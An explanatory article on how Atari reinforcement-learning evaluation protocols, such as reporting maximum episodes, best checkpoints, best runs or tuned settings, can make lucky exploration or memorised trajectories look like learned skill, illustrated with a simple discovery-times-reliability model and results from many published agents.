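# How Atari Evaluation Protocols Confuse Lucky Exploration with Learned Skill

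## How Atari agents are trained and scored

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested many agents on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent's reward is the points it scores, and papers rank agents by those points. The rules for such a test are called its evaluation protocol, and they differ from paper to paper.

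### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that most of this work runs on. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) contains an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware, and gives every game the same interface. The agent receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels, and sends back one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with the button either pressed or not. The ALE then returns the change in score since the last frame as the reward. Atari games were appealing partly because other people had designed them for human players, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit their own algorithms.

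The console draws 60 frames a second, but agents rarely choose an action for each one. Instead, the software repeats each chosen action for four or five frames, a practice called frame skipping, so the agent makes 12 to 15 decisions per second of play. An episode is one play of a game, from its start to game over or a time limit. Bellemare and colleagues set the limit at five minutes, while Lintunen and Machado (2026) allowed thirty in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*.

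Many games give the player several lives, and researchers disagree about whether losing one should end a training episode. Some end the episode at the first death so that the agent learns to avoid losing lives, but let test episodes continue until the game is over. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) advised against this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* because it gives the agent game-specific information and may not help.

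A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch, with its own random choices. It usually lasts 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of continuous play at the console's own speed, or 50 million decisions with a frame skip of four. During a run, researchers may save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and test them separately. Runs take a lot of computation, so researchers usually do only a few. Lintunen and Machado trained five per game for their main results. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, needed 128 graphics processors for two weeks to train their agent, and wrote that the amount of computation kept them from measuring how consistent their method was from run to run.

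The score is a convenient reward, but it does not always match what a human player would consider the goal of the game. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can earn many points by collecting the same small rewards repeatedly and ignoring the main goal.

### Policies, trial and error, and DQN

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what is on the screen to an action, or to a probability for each action. The policy is more or less arbitrary at the start of a training run. The agent tries actions, some of which happen to earn points, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to make those actions more likely in similar situations.

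The best-known algorithm of this kind for Atari is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. Its core is a neural network that takes in the last few frames and puts out one number per action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now. Later rewards count for slightly less than early ones. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number. To improve the estimates, the algorithm compares each one with a target:

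target = reward just received + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here γ (gamma) is a discount a little below 1. The algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the gap between estimate and target. If the agent jumps, touches a key and gets points, the estimate for that jump goes up. The next time the algorithm updates the move before the jump, its target includes the jump's new estimate, so that move gains value too. Repeated updates spread value backwards along the path. DQN also stores past experience and repeatedly relearns from it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when DQN's developers disabled this relearning. But all of this depends on a first reward. Until the agent receives one, every target consists of the network's own guesses, and the agent has no grounds for preferring one route to another.

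DQN was the first algorithm to play a large share of the Atari games at a human level, and its test procedure became a model for later papers. The training length of 200 million frames comes from DQN, and researchers kept it because it let them compare new results with DQN's. They also adopted the practices of starting test episodes with a random number of do-nothing actions and of testing the best policy from the whole of training. The DQN paper helped to spread the use of scores rescaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

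DQN uses a simple method, epsilon-greedy exploration, to find rewards. The agent takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action that looks best. For two comparison agents, Lintunen and Machado lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4 million frames and then kept it there.

Random exploration is enough in Space Invaders, since a player who moves and fires at random will soon hit something, but it rarely works in some other games. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) roughly sorts Atari games into easy and hard ones on this basis. It then divides the hard games into those with frequent rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and those with sparse rewards, where a player must complete a long, exact series of actions before scoring any points.

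Random exploration rarely finds a long sequence of correct actions, because the probabilities of choosing each one multiply. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff with two actions at each position. One action leads a step forward, the other leads over the edge and back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. With N positions, a random walker needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> steps to reach the reward. That is about a million steps for 20 positions, and each additional position doubles the number.

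Random actions might help an agent find something new, but they can also throw it off a route it has already learned. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this problem derailment in *Go-Explore*. On a route of 70 decisions with ε at 0.01, the chance of taking no random actions is 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or about 49%. With ε at 0.1, it is 0.9<sup>70</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. An agent will do better than this in practice because not every random action is fatal, but the longer and more exacting the route, the closer it comes to these figures.

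### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a labyrinth of rooms full of traps. The first points come from a key in the opening room, and reaching it takes roughly seventy decisions, by Lintunen and Machado's count. According to Sasikumar's *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole (a rope, in other descriptions), jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to the key. The order matters, and the explorer loses a life after a bad fall or on touching the enemy, a rolling skull.

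Salimans and Chen multiply the chances of completing each stage to get the chance of reaching the key, and estimate that uniformly random play earns about one reward in half a million steps. The first 4 million frames of the exploration schedule above contain a million decisions, so even if all of them were random, the agent could expect to reach the key about twice before its rate of random actions fell to 1%. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* reported in 2016 that no method based on deep reinforcement learning had yet learned a working policy for the game. DQN scored 0 after its 200 million frames.

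An agent can reach the first key with epsilon-greedy exploration. Sasikumar trained a simpler agent that used a fixed list of visual features instead of DQN's neural network. After about 20 million frames it fetched the key consistently, but then it stopped improving. It seldom left the room, and when it did, it went left and immediately died in the laser beams. The opening room is one of 24 on the first level. To finish the level, a player must visit at least 15 of them and collect three of the four keys, saving two of those keys until near the end.

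Pitfall is harder still, for a different reason. The player runs through a jungle of 255 rooms looking for treasure. The whole game has only 32 positive rewards, while many ordinary actions bring small penalties, so an agent that explores first learns that moving around loses points. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the agent usually ends up standing still or shuffling back and forth near the start. Exploring more widely does not necessarily raise the score either. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), only a handful of treasure rooms contain rewards, and reaching more of the other rooms adds hazards without adding points.

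The mean scores that Lintunen and Machado collected from the last tenth of training give an idea of the range. Rainbow combines DQN with several later improvements. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it. Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's own agent, discovers reusable pieces of behaviour and chooses among them. The rows do not all use the same protocol.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
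|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −229 |
| Human reference | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| DQN | 0 | −338 |
| Rainbow | 40 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 1,829 | −0.1 |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | −3 |

As of October 2026, Lintunen and Machado knew of no agent learning from a single stream of play that had scored above zero on Pitfall. The zeros and near-zeros in that column are hard to interpret, because an agent that scores 0 has beaten random play by 229 points and may have done so by never moving. The same problem appeared in the first ALE experiments, where Bellemare and colleagues got their best results in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis from a baseline that in effect did not play.

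Wayfarer's score of −3 could mislead in the opposite direction, because it doesn't reflect some of what the agent had learned. A fifth of the way through training, Lintunen and Machado ran some of its learned behaviours separately. One crossed a deadly puddle in a coordinated sequence, and another jumped over holes in the ground and climbed back up whenever it fell in.

### The same buttons, the same game

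The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator has none either. Machado and colleagues explain that in almost all games, play begins in the same state every time, and the current state and the agent's action determine what happens next. Anyone who records the actions of a successful episode frame by frame and replays them from the same start will get the same episode and the same final score.

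This makes it possible to play well without looking at the screen. Someone walking from bed to the kitchen at night with the light on can see the door, steer towards it and go around a chair in the way. They could also shut their eyes and rely on steps they had counted before, walking six forward, turning left and walking nine more. Both walks end in the kitchen as long as nobody has moved the furniture. In closed-loop play, the agent chooses each action in response to the current screen, like the person walking with the light on. In open-loop play, it executes a fixed series of actions without using the screen, like the person counting steps.

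The original ALE is deterministic, so a memorised series of button presses earns the same score every time and cannot be distinguished by score alone from play that responds to the screen. This is true even for an agent like DQN, which takes the screen as its input. If every episode unfolds in the same way, the agent may only see the screens along its own path, and it could have learned little more than which button to press at each of them.

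When a paper reports an agent's score on a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the score alone isn't enough to tell what the agent can do. An agent with 2,500 points may have stumbled on the right moves once, in one episode of one run. It may be repeating a fixed series of moves that works only from one exact starting position. Or it may be able to climb the ladders and clear the skull whenever it needs to, even when it arrives half a second late.

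## Finding a reward and being able to earn it again

The possible explanations for a score of 2,500 imply different results if the work is repeated. Researchers can repeat it either by training a new agent from scratch with new random choices or by letting an already trained agent play again.

A discovery is the first time a run reaches a given reward. Exploration luck is the part of a result that depends on whether chance actions in that run or episode reached the reward. If one run's success was mostly luck, most new runs of the same algorithm will miss the reward. Learned skill is the ability to earn a reward again reliably when conditions vary slightly, such as when a button press lasts a frame too long. A memorised trajectory is a fixed series of actions played open-loop, which works only if nothing in the game changes.

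Skill can begin with luck, as when an agent touches the key by accident and learns from this how to fetch it every time. Memorised trajectories often begin with a lucky find too. It therefore helps to ask separately how often runs find the reward and what the agents can do after finding it.

### A simple model

Suppose a game has a single reward worth v points, which an agent can earn once per episode. Let d be the share of runs that discover the reward during training, and r the chance that an agent from such a run earns it again in a test episode. Agents from the other runs never earn it. Over many runs and many test episodes,

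mean score = d × r × v

This formula is only an illustration, made up for the purpose, and not a standard measure in the field. With v = 5,000, three very different algorithms have the same mean score:

| d | r | Mean score | Ten runs with ten test episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 500 | One run earns the reward in every episode, nine runs never do |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 | Every run earns the reward in one episode out of ten |
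| 0.2 | 0.5 | 500 | Two runs earn the reward in half their episodes, eight runs never do |

In every row, 10 of the 100 test episodes end with 5,000 points and 90 end with zero. Even a full list of the 100 scores would look the same for all three algorithms, unless it showed which run each score came from.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the agents. With d = 0.1 and r = 1, they can train ten or twenty agents, keep one that works and collect 5,000 points in every episode. With d = 1 and r = 0.1, choosing among the agents doesn't help, because each fails in nine episodes out of ten. The difference also affects how to improve the algorithm. One that rarely finds the reward needs better exploration, while one that finds it in every run but usually fails to earn it again needs to learn more from what it has found.

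Rare discovery also makes a small experiment much less informative. With five runs of the algorithm at d = 0.1 and r = 1, there is a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that no run finds the reward, which gives a mean of 0, and a 33% chance that exactly one does, which gives a mean of 1,000. The mean can't equal the true average of 500. Five runs with d = 1 and r = 0.1, tested for 100 episodes each, would usually give a mean between 400 and 600.

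Neither d nor r separates skill from memorisation, so the model must also include how far r falls when the game is slightly disturbed. If r′ is the chance of earning the reward under a stated disturbance, such as a random delay at the start, then a perfect memoriser has r = 1 and r′ near 0. An agent with a real but imperfect skill might have r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.85, and it would score below the memoriser in the undisturbed game.

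Machado and colleagues measured a drop of this kind with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for the best fixed sequence of actions. Its average score in Asterix was 6,909 in the undisturbed game and 308 when the game sometimes repeated the previous action, a drop of 96%. DQN's average fell from 3,501 to 3,123, a drop of 11%. These are scores, not success rates, but the contrast matches the model's prediction.

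### Hard cases

If an agent reaches the key only once in training, that discovery adds to d, but its r is near 0 because it hasn't learned the skill. Many agents spend some time in this state, and how long depends on the algorithm. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, recorded when agents found a reward for the first, second and third time. In their DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal, and it gets a reward only at the end. The layout changes between episodes, so memorising a trajectory is of little use.

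One of their agents received a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and another received a bonus for reaching situations it predicted badly. The agent with varied actions found the reward first, after an average of 0.59 million frames, compared with 1.09 million for the agent with the prediction bonus. But it took 3.30 million frames to find the reward for the third time, while the agent with the prediction bonus took 1.68 million. Ranking the agents by first discovery therefore gives a different order from ranking them by third discovery. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the 3.30 million figure has a standard deviation of 3.1 million, so a larger experiment might reverse the order for the third discovery.

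An agent that replays a fixed recording has no skill under these definitions, however high its r. Neither does a DQN agent that has only memorised one path, because the definitions concern what an agent can do when conditions vary, not how it works internally. Turning a recording into a skill requires further training, which can fail. Ecoffet and colleagues took recordings that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and tried to train agents to complete it with random disturbances added. When they used a single recording, only 40% of attempts succeeded.

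Sasikumar's agent is a different kind of borderline case. It fetched the first key consistently but hardly ever got further, so its skill was limited to that key. This means d and r apply to each reward separately, not to the whole game. In a game with several rewards, the mean score is the sum of d × r × v over all of them, and for this agent nearly the whole sum comes from the key. Later rewards are also harder to earn reliably, because the agent has to get through everything before them.

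An agent that explores well but forgets is the hardest to classify. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of Rainbow with an added reward for exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent quickly reached 6,600 points and then made no further progress. Its stored experience already included play from beyond that point, which suggests that poor exploration was not the cause.

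To find the cause, Fedus and colleagues made a copy of the agent that started every episode where the original had got stuck. The copy trained only on what came afterwards, and its learning could not affect the original. The copy reliably got further and reached a maximum score of 14,500. A new agent with random initial settings also got further when it started from that point. Training the original for longer or giving it a larger network did not help. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the network could not learn about the later part of the game without spoiling what it had learned about the earlier part. When they trained an agent on any one of the first five stages of the game, its predictions for the other four got worse.

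In terms of the model, this agent had got beyond the plateau but could not learn a skill from those visits. The 14,500 figure is a maximum, so it shows that the copy could get that far, but not how often it did. Still, it shows that a stalled score can have a cause other than failed exploration.

### From a score to a competence

The argument that a score does not by itself show competence goes as follows:

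1. An agent is competent at earning a reward if it can earn it again, reliably, when conditions vary slightly.
2. A score records the points from particular episodes under particular conditions.
3. In a sparse-reward game that never varies, a chance find, a memorised trajectory and a learned skill can all lead to the same score.
4. Agents of these kinds differ in how often they would earn the reward again under slightly different conditions.
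5. So the score alone does not establish that the agent is competent.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is truer of some games than of others. In Space Invaders, a high score is the sum of many separate hits, and chance is unlikely to account for all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score can depend on a handful of events.

Even there, a score reported in enough detail can be good evidence against luck. At the rate Salimans and Chen estimated, random play would reach the key in fewer than 1% of five-minute episodes. An agent that gets it in 50 of 100 test episodes is not doing so by chance. But if we know only that an agent got the key in its best episode out of several thousand, chance remains a good explanation.

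Finding rewards can be a skill rather than luck, since some exploration methods search far more cleverly than others. A method with this skill should find the rewards again when someone repeats the training, so d should be high. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration part of Go-Explore 100 times, and 57 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. They cite an earlier method that did so in 10% of its runs.

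That is a large difference, although most earlier methods faced random variation during training and Go-Explore did not. A single successful run of each method would not have revealed it. The best of five runs would not have revealed it reliably either, because five runs include at least one success 99% of the time when d = 0.57 and 41% of the time when d = 0.1.

A high d also describes the algorithm more than any agent it produces. An agent that has learned to fetch one key may be bad at finding anything else.

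Another objection is that memorising is legitimate in a game that never varies, because a fixed series of actions that earns 5,000 points every time solves the game. Whether this is right depends on what the game stands for. Someone who cares about this exact program may need only a recording. Go-Explore, for example, found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using such searches to find bugs before a game's release, and an exact recording is ideal for a programmer who has to fix one.

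Most researchers, however, use Atari games as stand-ins for other problems. Machado and colleagues argue that in most problems of interest it is difficult or impossible to reproduce an exact sequence of situations and actions, so an agent has to respond to the situation it is in. Ecoffet and colleagues agree that the final agent must cope with variation, but they argue that a memorised trajectory can be a useful halfway stage in training, because engineers often train robots in simulators, which they can make perfectly repeatable. On either view, a high r in an undisturbed game is not enough for a robot, and r′ has to be high as well.

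### Averages that describe no single run

The model so far includes only whether discovery happens in a run. Runs also differ in when it happens, which can make an average learning curve misleading.

Suppose ten runs discover a reward of 5,000 points after 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200 million frames, and each agent earns it in every episode from then on. Each run's curve is flat at 0, jumps once and is flat again at 5,000. The average of the ten curves rises by 500 points every 20 million frames, and with a few hundred runs it would look like a smooth slope. The average at any moment is 5,000 times the share of runs that have discovered the reward by then, though a reader might mistake its rise for gradual improvement. At 100 million frames the average is 2,500, with five agents scoring 5,000 and five scoring 0.

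*A learning gap between neuroscience and reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a sparse-reward task in which individual runs typically either stayed at a 0% success rate or jumped to about 50%, so the mean over ten runs reflected how many had failed to learn.

Psychologists have known about this problem for much longer. *Slow or sudden*, an article on learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s. In the 1950s, William Estes pointed out that countless different sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this to people and animals learning to sort things by a rule. If each learner discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the group appears to learn it gradually.

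Animal research offers a measured version of d × r. Pamir, Szyszka and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, analysed data on 3,298 bees. In most of the experiments, the bees learned to extend their mouthparts at a smell that had come with sugar. The group's average response rose over several trials, then levelled off close to the share of bees that ever responded multiplied by how consistently those bees went on responding.

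In one group of 118 bees, about 80% responded at least once, and those that did responded in 88% of later trials. Multiplying the two gives a plateau of about 70% in the group's response rate, but a typical bee either responded most of the time or not at all. Across the data sets that Pamir and colleagues checked, this multiplication rule was off by less than 1% on average.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per algorithm and task. They measured each run by its average score over all of training, so a run scores lower if it learns late or fails to learn. The 100 results formed a rough bell curve in some tasks, but in others they had a long tail on one side or fell into two separate groups. Only about 32% of the sets of 100 results showed no significant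 departure from a normal distribution.

The clearest example was a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30% of the PPO runs failed and formed a separate cluster near zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, excluded this cluster entirely. The average learning curve matched none of the individual runs.

Some comparisons are reliable despite such variation. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games, then set aside the best and worst 5% of runs. The remaining DQN runs scored between 11 and 28 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the games, while the remaining Rainbow runs scored between 49 and 63. Chance differences between runs were large for both algorithms, but even the weaker Rainbow runs generally beat the better DQN runs, so a comparison with only a few runs would probably have ranked the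 two correctly.

Relying on a few runs is much riskier when the results fall into two groups. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the mean is about −425, although most agents get about −450 and some get −250. If those were the only two outcomes, about one agent in eight would get −250.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to devise new learning algorithms. It lists all ten results for one of these algorithms on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Eight runs solved the task, with an average score of −131, and two failed, each scoring −200, for an overall mean of −144.9. If only three of those ten runs had been done, chosen at random, there would have been a 47% chance of seeing no failures.

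## Maximum and mean scores

With only a few runs, researchers can miss failures by chance. Reporting the maximum score instead of the mean leaves out the failures however many runs there are. In papers, "maximum" can mean the best episode, the best checkpoint of a run, the best run, or the best of several versions of the algorithm with different settings. Each choice introduces a different kind of luck, and testing the winner again corrects for only some of them.

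### The best episode

An agent that has a 2% chance of earning a 5,000-point reward in each test episode, and otherwise scores 0, has a mean score of 100. Over 100 episodes, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of earning the reward at least once. Its maximum score is then 5,000, the same as that of an agent that earns the reward in every episode. The chance of at least one success is 45% with 30 episodes, and success is practically certain with 500, so the maximum depends partly on how many episodes the researchers run.

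Random play can reach a respectable maximum score if it goes on long enough. Salimans and Chen estimate that a random player of Montezuma's Revenge gets one reward in half a million steps. It could therefore expect about 100 rewards in the 50 million decisions of a standard run, but its mean score would still round to 0. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps.

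Random Network Distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent has visited. The predictions are poor on screens unlike those, so RND adds the size of the error to the game's points as the bonus.

In the main comparison, RND's mean score on Montezuma's Revenge at the end of training was 8,152. In a separate experiment, the mean was 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames, but one run scored 17,500 in its best episode and completed the first level once. Even at five minutes per episode, 1.6 billion frames would amount to about 89,000 episodes.

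To save two keys until near the end of the level, the agent must give up the points it could get immediately by opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues write that their agent had too little incentive to do this and stumbled on it only rarely. Ecoffet and colleagues credit the earlier method, RND, with solving the level in 10% of its runs. That percentage estimates d, the share of runs that discover something, not r, the chance that the agent can do it again.

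Even agents that are not trained to score can reach high maximum scores. In another experiment, Burda and colleagues trained agents with only the bonus, without the game's points. Four out of five runs of the best version still had an episode with 6,700 points, because agents have to collect keys and open doors to see new rooms, and both earn points. Once the rooms had become familiar, the bonus no longer rewarded repeating those episodes, and the agents' scores were not consistently high.

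The literature can report both a maximum and a mean score for the same agent. In a table of mean scores, Burda and colleagues give 3,700 as the previous record on Montezuma's Revenge, from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Elsewhere they mention that paper's best score of 6,600. A reader who compared RND's mean of 8,152 with 6,600 would think the improvement was much smaller than it was.

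On Pitfall, the choice of number can decide whether an agent seems to have made any progress at all. Keramati, Whang and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning*, presented an agent called SOORL. It learns simple rules for how objects in the game move and interact, then uses them to plan ahead, treating anything it has not yet tried as promising. It had help that most agents lack, since it received the positions of objects, which the researchers extracted from the console's memory and the screen. They trained it 20 times, for 50 episodes each. These are the scores in circulation:

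| Score | What it describes |
|---|---|
| −193.5 | Mean over all episodes and all runs |
| About 200 | Average across runs at the end of training, according to Ecoffet and colleagues |
| 606.6 | The "best episode across all runs" |
| 4,000 | The highest score, shown in a sample video |

The third number is hard to interpret. Ecoffet and colleagues describe it as the average score of the best run, but Keramati and colleagues call it the score for the best episode and report a spread of ±1,254.5, which a single episode cannot have. Keramati's group may have averaged the first episodes of all 20 runs, then the second episodes and so on, and reported the highest of the 50 averages.

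If SOORL's score of 606.6 is the highest of 50 averages, chance could account for it. The standard error of a mean, which is the typical size of its chance error, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. Here that would be 1,254.5/√20, or about 280 points. If all 50 averages had a true value of zero and independent, bell-shaped errors of this size, the highest would be about 630. The real errors were probably more lopsided, but 606.6 is weak evidence that SOORL averaged above zero at any stage.

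Better evidence is that more than 80% of SOORL's runs earned a positive reward at some point in their 50 episodes. Hardly any earlier agent had earned one without human demonstrations. SOORL was therefore good at finding rewards, even though its mean score was close to the −229 of random play. Ecoffet and colleagues note that it played a version of the game without randomness.

### The best checkpoint

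DQN's developers tested their agent at regular intervals during training. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, a run that produces a good network partway through may not end with one. Choosing the best checkpoint addresses this problem but introduces a bias.

Suppose a run produces 200 checkpoints, one for every million frames, all with the same true mean score of 1,000 points. The researchers measure each with a standard error of 100. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 200 measurements is on average about 2.7 standard errors above the truth, so the "best" checkpoint appears to score about 1,270. Statisticians call this selection bias. It grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.5 standard errors for 10 to 2.2 for 50. Testing each checkpoint for four times as many episodes would halve both the standard error and the bias.

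The relative error can be much larger in a sparse-reward game. Suppose each of 200 checkpoints has a 1 in 50 chance of earning 5,000 points in an episode and otherwise earns nothing, so its true mean is 100. If researchers test each checkpoint for 25 episodes, there is a 93% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times, which gives it a measured mean of at least 600, six times its true mean.

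The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again and report only the new result. The first test favoured checkpoints with lucky episodes, but that luck does not carry over to new episodes. Machado and colleagues recommend this second, independent test and cite a 2016 paper by Ziyu Wang and others that used one.

DQN's evaluation procedure is less clear, because published accounts differ. Machado and colleagues write that DQN's developers evaluated the best policy at the end of training over a number of episodes without further learning, which sounds like a separate test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) instead lists DQN among the papers that reported the maximum score from evaluations during training. The discrepancy matters because many later papers copied DQN's procedure.

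During the last stage of training, Ecoffet and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 13 million frames. They tested 10 to 50 checkpoints chosen at random from those that had come close to matching a recorded solution, then retested the highest scorer. Each test covered at least 155 episodes, five for each of 31 slightly different starts. If the candidates had been equally good, the highest score in the first test would have been 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors too high on average. The retest removed this bias.

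However, retesting the checkpoint does not make it typical of its run. Retesting also cannot correct for a lucky run, and DQN's original results came from a single run per game.

Some scores reported as means also involve taking a maximum. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) tested an agent that learns which part of the screen it controls and gets a bonus for moving that part to places it has rarely been. Throughout training, they calculated the mean score of the agent's 40 most recent episodes. They then averaged the highest value this mean reached in each of three runs. This limits the effect of any single lucky episode, but a lucky or short-lived stretch of 40 can still raise the score.

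A maximum of this kind can never fall as training goes on. In the game Private Eye, Choi and colleagues report the same score, 5,316 points, after 50 million and 100 million steps. In the second half of training, the agent evidently did not improve on its earlier best stretch, but the two scores would be the same whether it held that level or lost it entirely.

### Scores at fixed points in training

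Machado and colleagues proposed reporting four scores, each the mean of the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 or 200 million frames. There is no separate test phase, so the agent is still learning and exploring during these episodes. Because the frame counts are the same for every algorithm, researchers can't pick the checkpoint at which their own agent happened to do best.

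They use the shooting game Centipede to show why this matters, comparing DQN with Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm. In place of DQN's neural network, Sarsa(λ) used a fixed list of visual features called Blob-PROST. The scores are averages over 24 runs for Sarsa(λ) and five for DQN.

| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
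| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

If each algorithm were judged by its best row, Sarsa(λ) would win by a factor of five. By the end of training, its score has fallen 92% from its peak and DQN is ahead. The peak is a mean over 24 runs with a standard deviation of only 1,341, so it was not a lucky measurement, and Sarsa(λ) had learned to play Centipede well before it lost the skill.

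A retest of the best checkpoint would therefore have confirmed a score of about 15,600, and someone who only wanted a good Centipede player could have used that checkpoint. But readers can see from the four scores together that the agent once played well and that further training ruined it. They would have missed the decline if they had only the retest, and the earlier success if they had only the final score.

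Machado and colleagues also considered the area under the learning curve, in effect the mean score over all of training. This measure penalises brief spikes, but in Centipede it would still have put Sarsa(λ) well ahead of DQN, because the collapse came late.

Drops in score are common, though rarely so dramatic. DQN's score at 200 million frames was the highest of its four in only 35 of the 60 games, so choosing the best of the four would have improved its result in the other 25. Much of this may be noise, because none of DQN's declines between 100 and 200 million frames was statistically significant, although five runs per game may have been too few to detect a real decline.

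Scoring agents while they learn gives a poor score to an algorithm that explores throughout training and plays well only once it stops exploring. Machado and colleagues accept this drawback because they want agents that keep improving as they gain experience. Researchers who plan to train an agent once and then freeze it have less reason to accept it. They can still avoid choosing when to score the agent after seeing its results by fixing the amount of training in advance, as in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), which lists mean scores after 40 million frames.

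### The best run

An algorithm that succeeds in 10% of its training runs has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of at least one success in ten runs. If researchers report only the best run, readers will usually see a success, although nine out of ten new runs would fail. Retesting the agent from the best run does not correct this, because an agent that first found the reward by luck may have learned to earn it every time.

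A mean and standard deviation together sometimes reveal such a case. After 100 million frames of Venture, the 24 Sarsa(λ) runs of Machado and colleagues had a mean of 53.8 and a standard deviation of 263.7, about √24 times the mean. If one of n runs scores v and the others all score 0, the mean is v/n and the standard deviation is v/√n, which is √n times the mean. No other set of n nonnegative scores has such a high ratio of standard deviation to mean.

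The standard deviation of 263.7 is 4.9 times the mean of 53.8, and 4.9 is also the square root of 24, the number of runs. This is the ratio we would see if only one run scored, so one run must have averaged about 1,290 points while the other 23 scored nothing or almost nothing. The human reference score for Venture is 1,188. If the researchers had reported only their best run, they could have claimed better-than-human play in a game where nearly every run failed. The mean of 53.8 does not describe any of the runs either. By 200 million frames it had risen to 139.3, probably because a few more runs had found the reward.

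Freeway runs may split in the same way early in training. The player guides a chicken across a road and scores by reaching the other side, so an agent that never gets across has no points to learn from. After 10 million frames, the five DQN runs of Machado and colleagues had a mean score of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 8.1. By 50 million frames, the mean was 31.7 and the standard deviation was 0.7, so all five had learned to cross.

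The early figures are consistent with four runs scoring about 17 points and one scoring 0, which would mean that one run had not yet discovered the reward. They are equally consistent with five runs spread evenly between 4 and 24 points, so readers would need the five individual scores to tell the two cases apart.

Some researchers test agents after just 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, a 25th of the training these runs had. With so little training, a Freeway result could depend heavily on how many runs happened to get a chicken across at all. More training does not always solve the problem. Choi and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, A2C, for 400 million frames, and its three runs averaged only 7.2 points, even when scored on each run's best stretch. With their exploration bonus, the average was 34.0.

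Burda and colleagues saw luck change their results between runs. They averaged five runs of one version of RND on Montezuma's Revenge, then later did ten new runs and got very different results. Their main explanation is that scores in this game depend on a few either-or choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right, though small changes to their code may also have contributed. In their largest experiment, with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the mean was 10,070, but one run averaged 14,415, so reporting that run alone would have raised the score by 43%.

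### The best settings

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly each new experience changes the network. Researchers normally try several values and keep the best, but this biases the reported score if it comes from the same runs they used to choose the value.

If researchers try eight settings with three runs each, and the settings make no difference, the highest of the eight means will still be too high by about 1.4 standard errors on average, or 0.8 of the standard deviation between runs. Choosing the best setting separately for each game inflates the score this way in every game. If the settings do make a difference, the algorithm also benefits from game-specific tuning that a rival with one fixed setting does not get. Machado and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters on a few training games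 and then keeping them fixed for the others.

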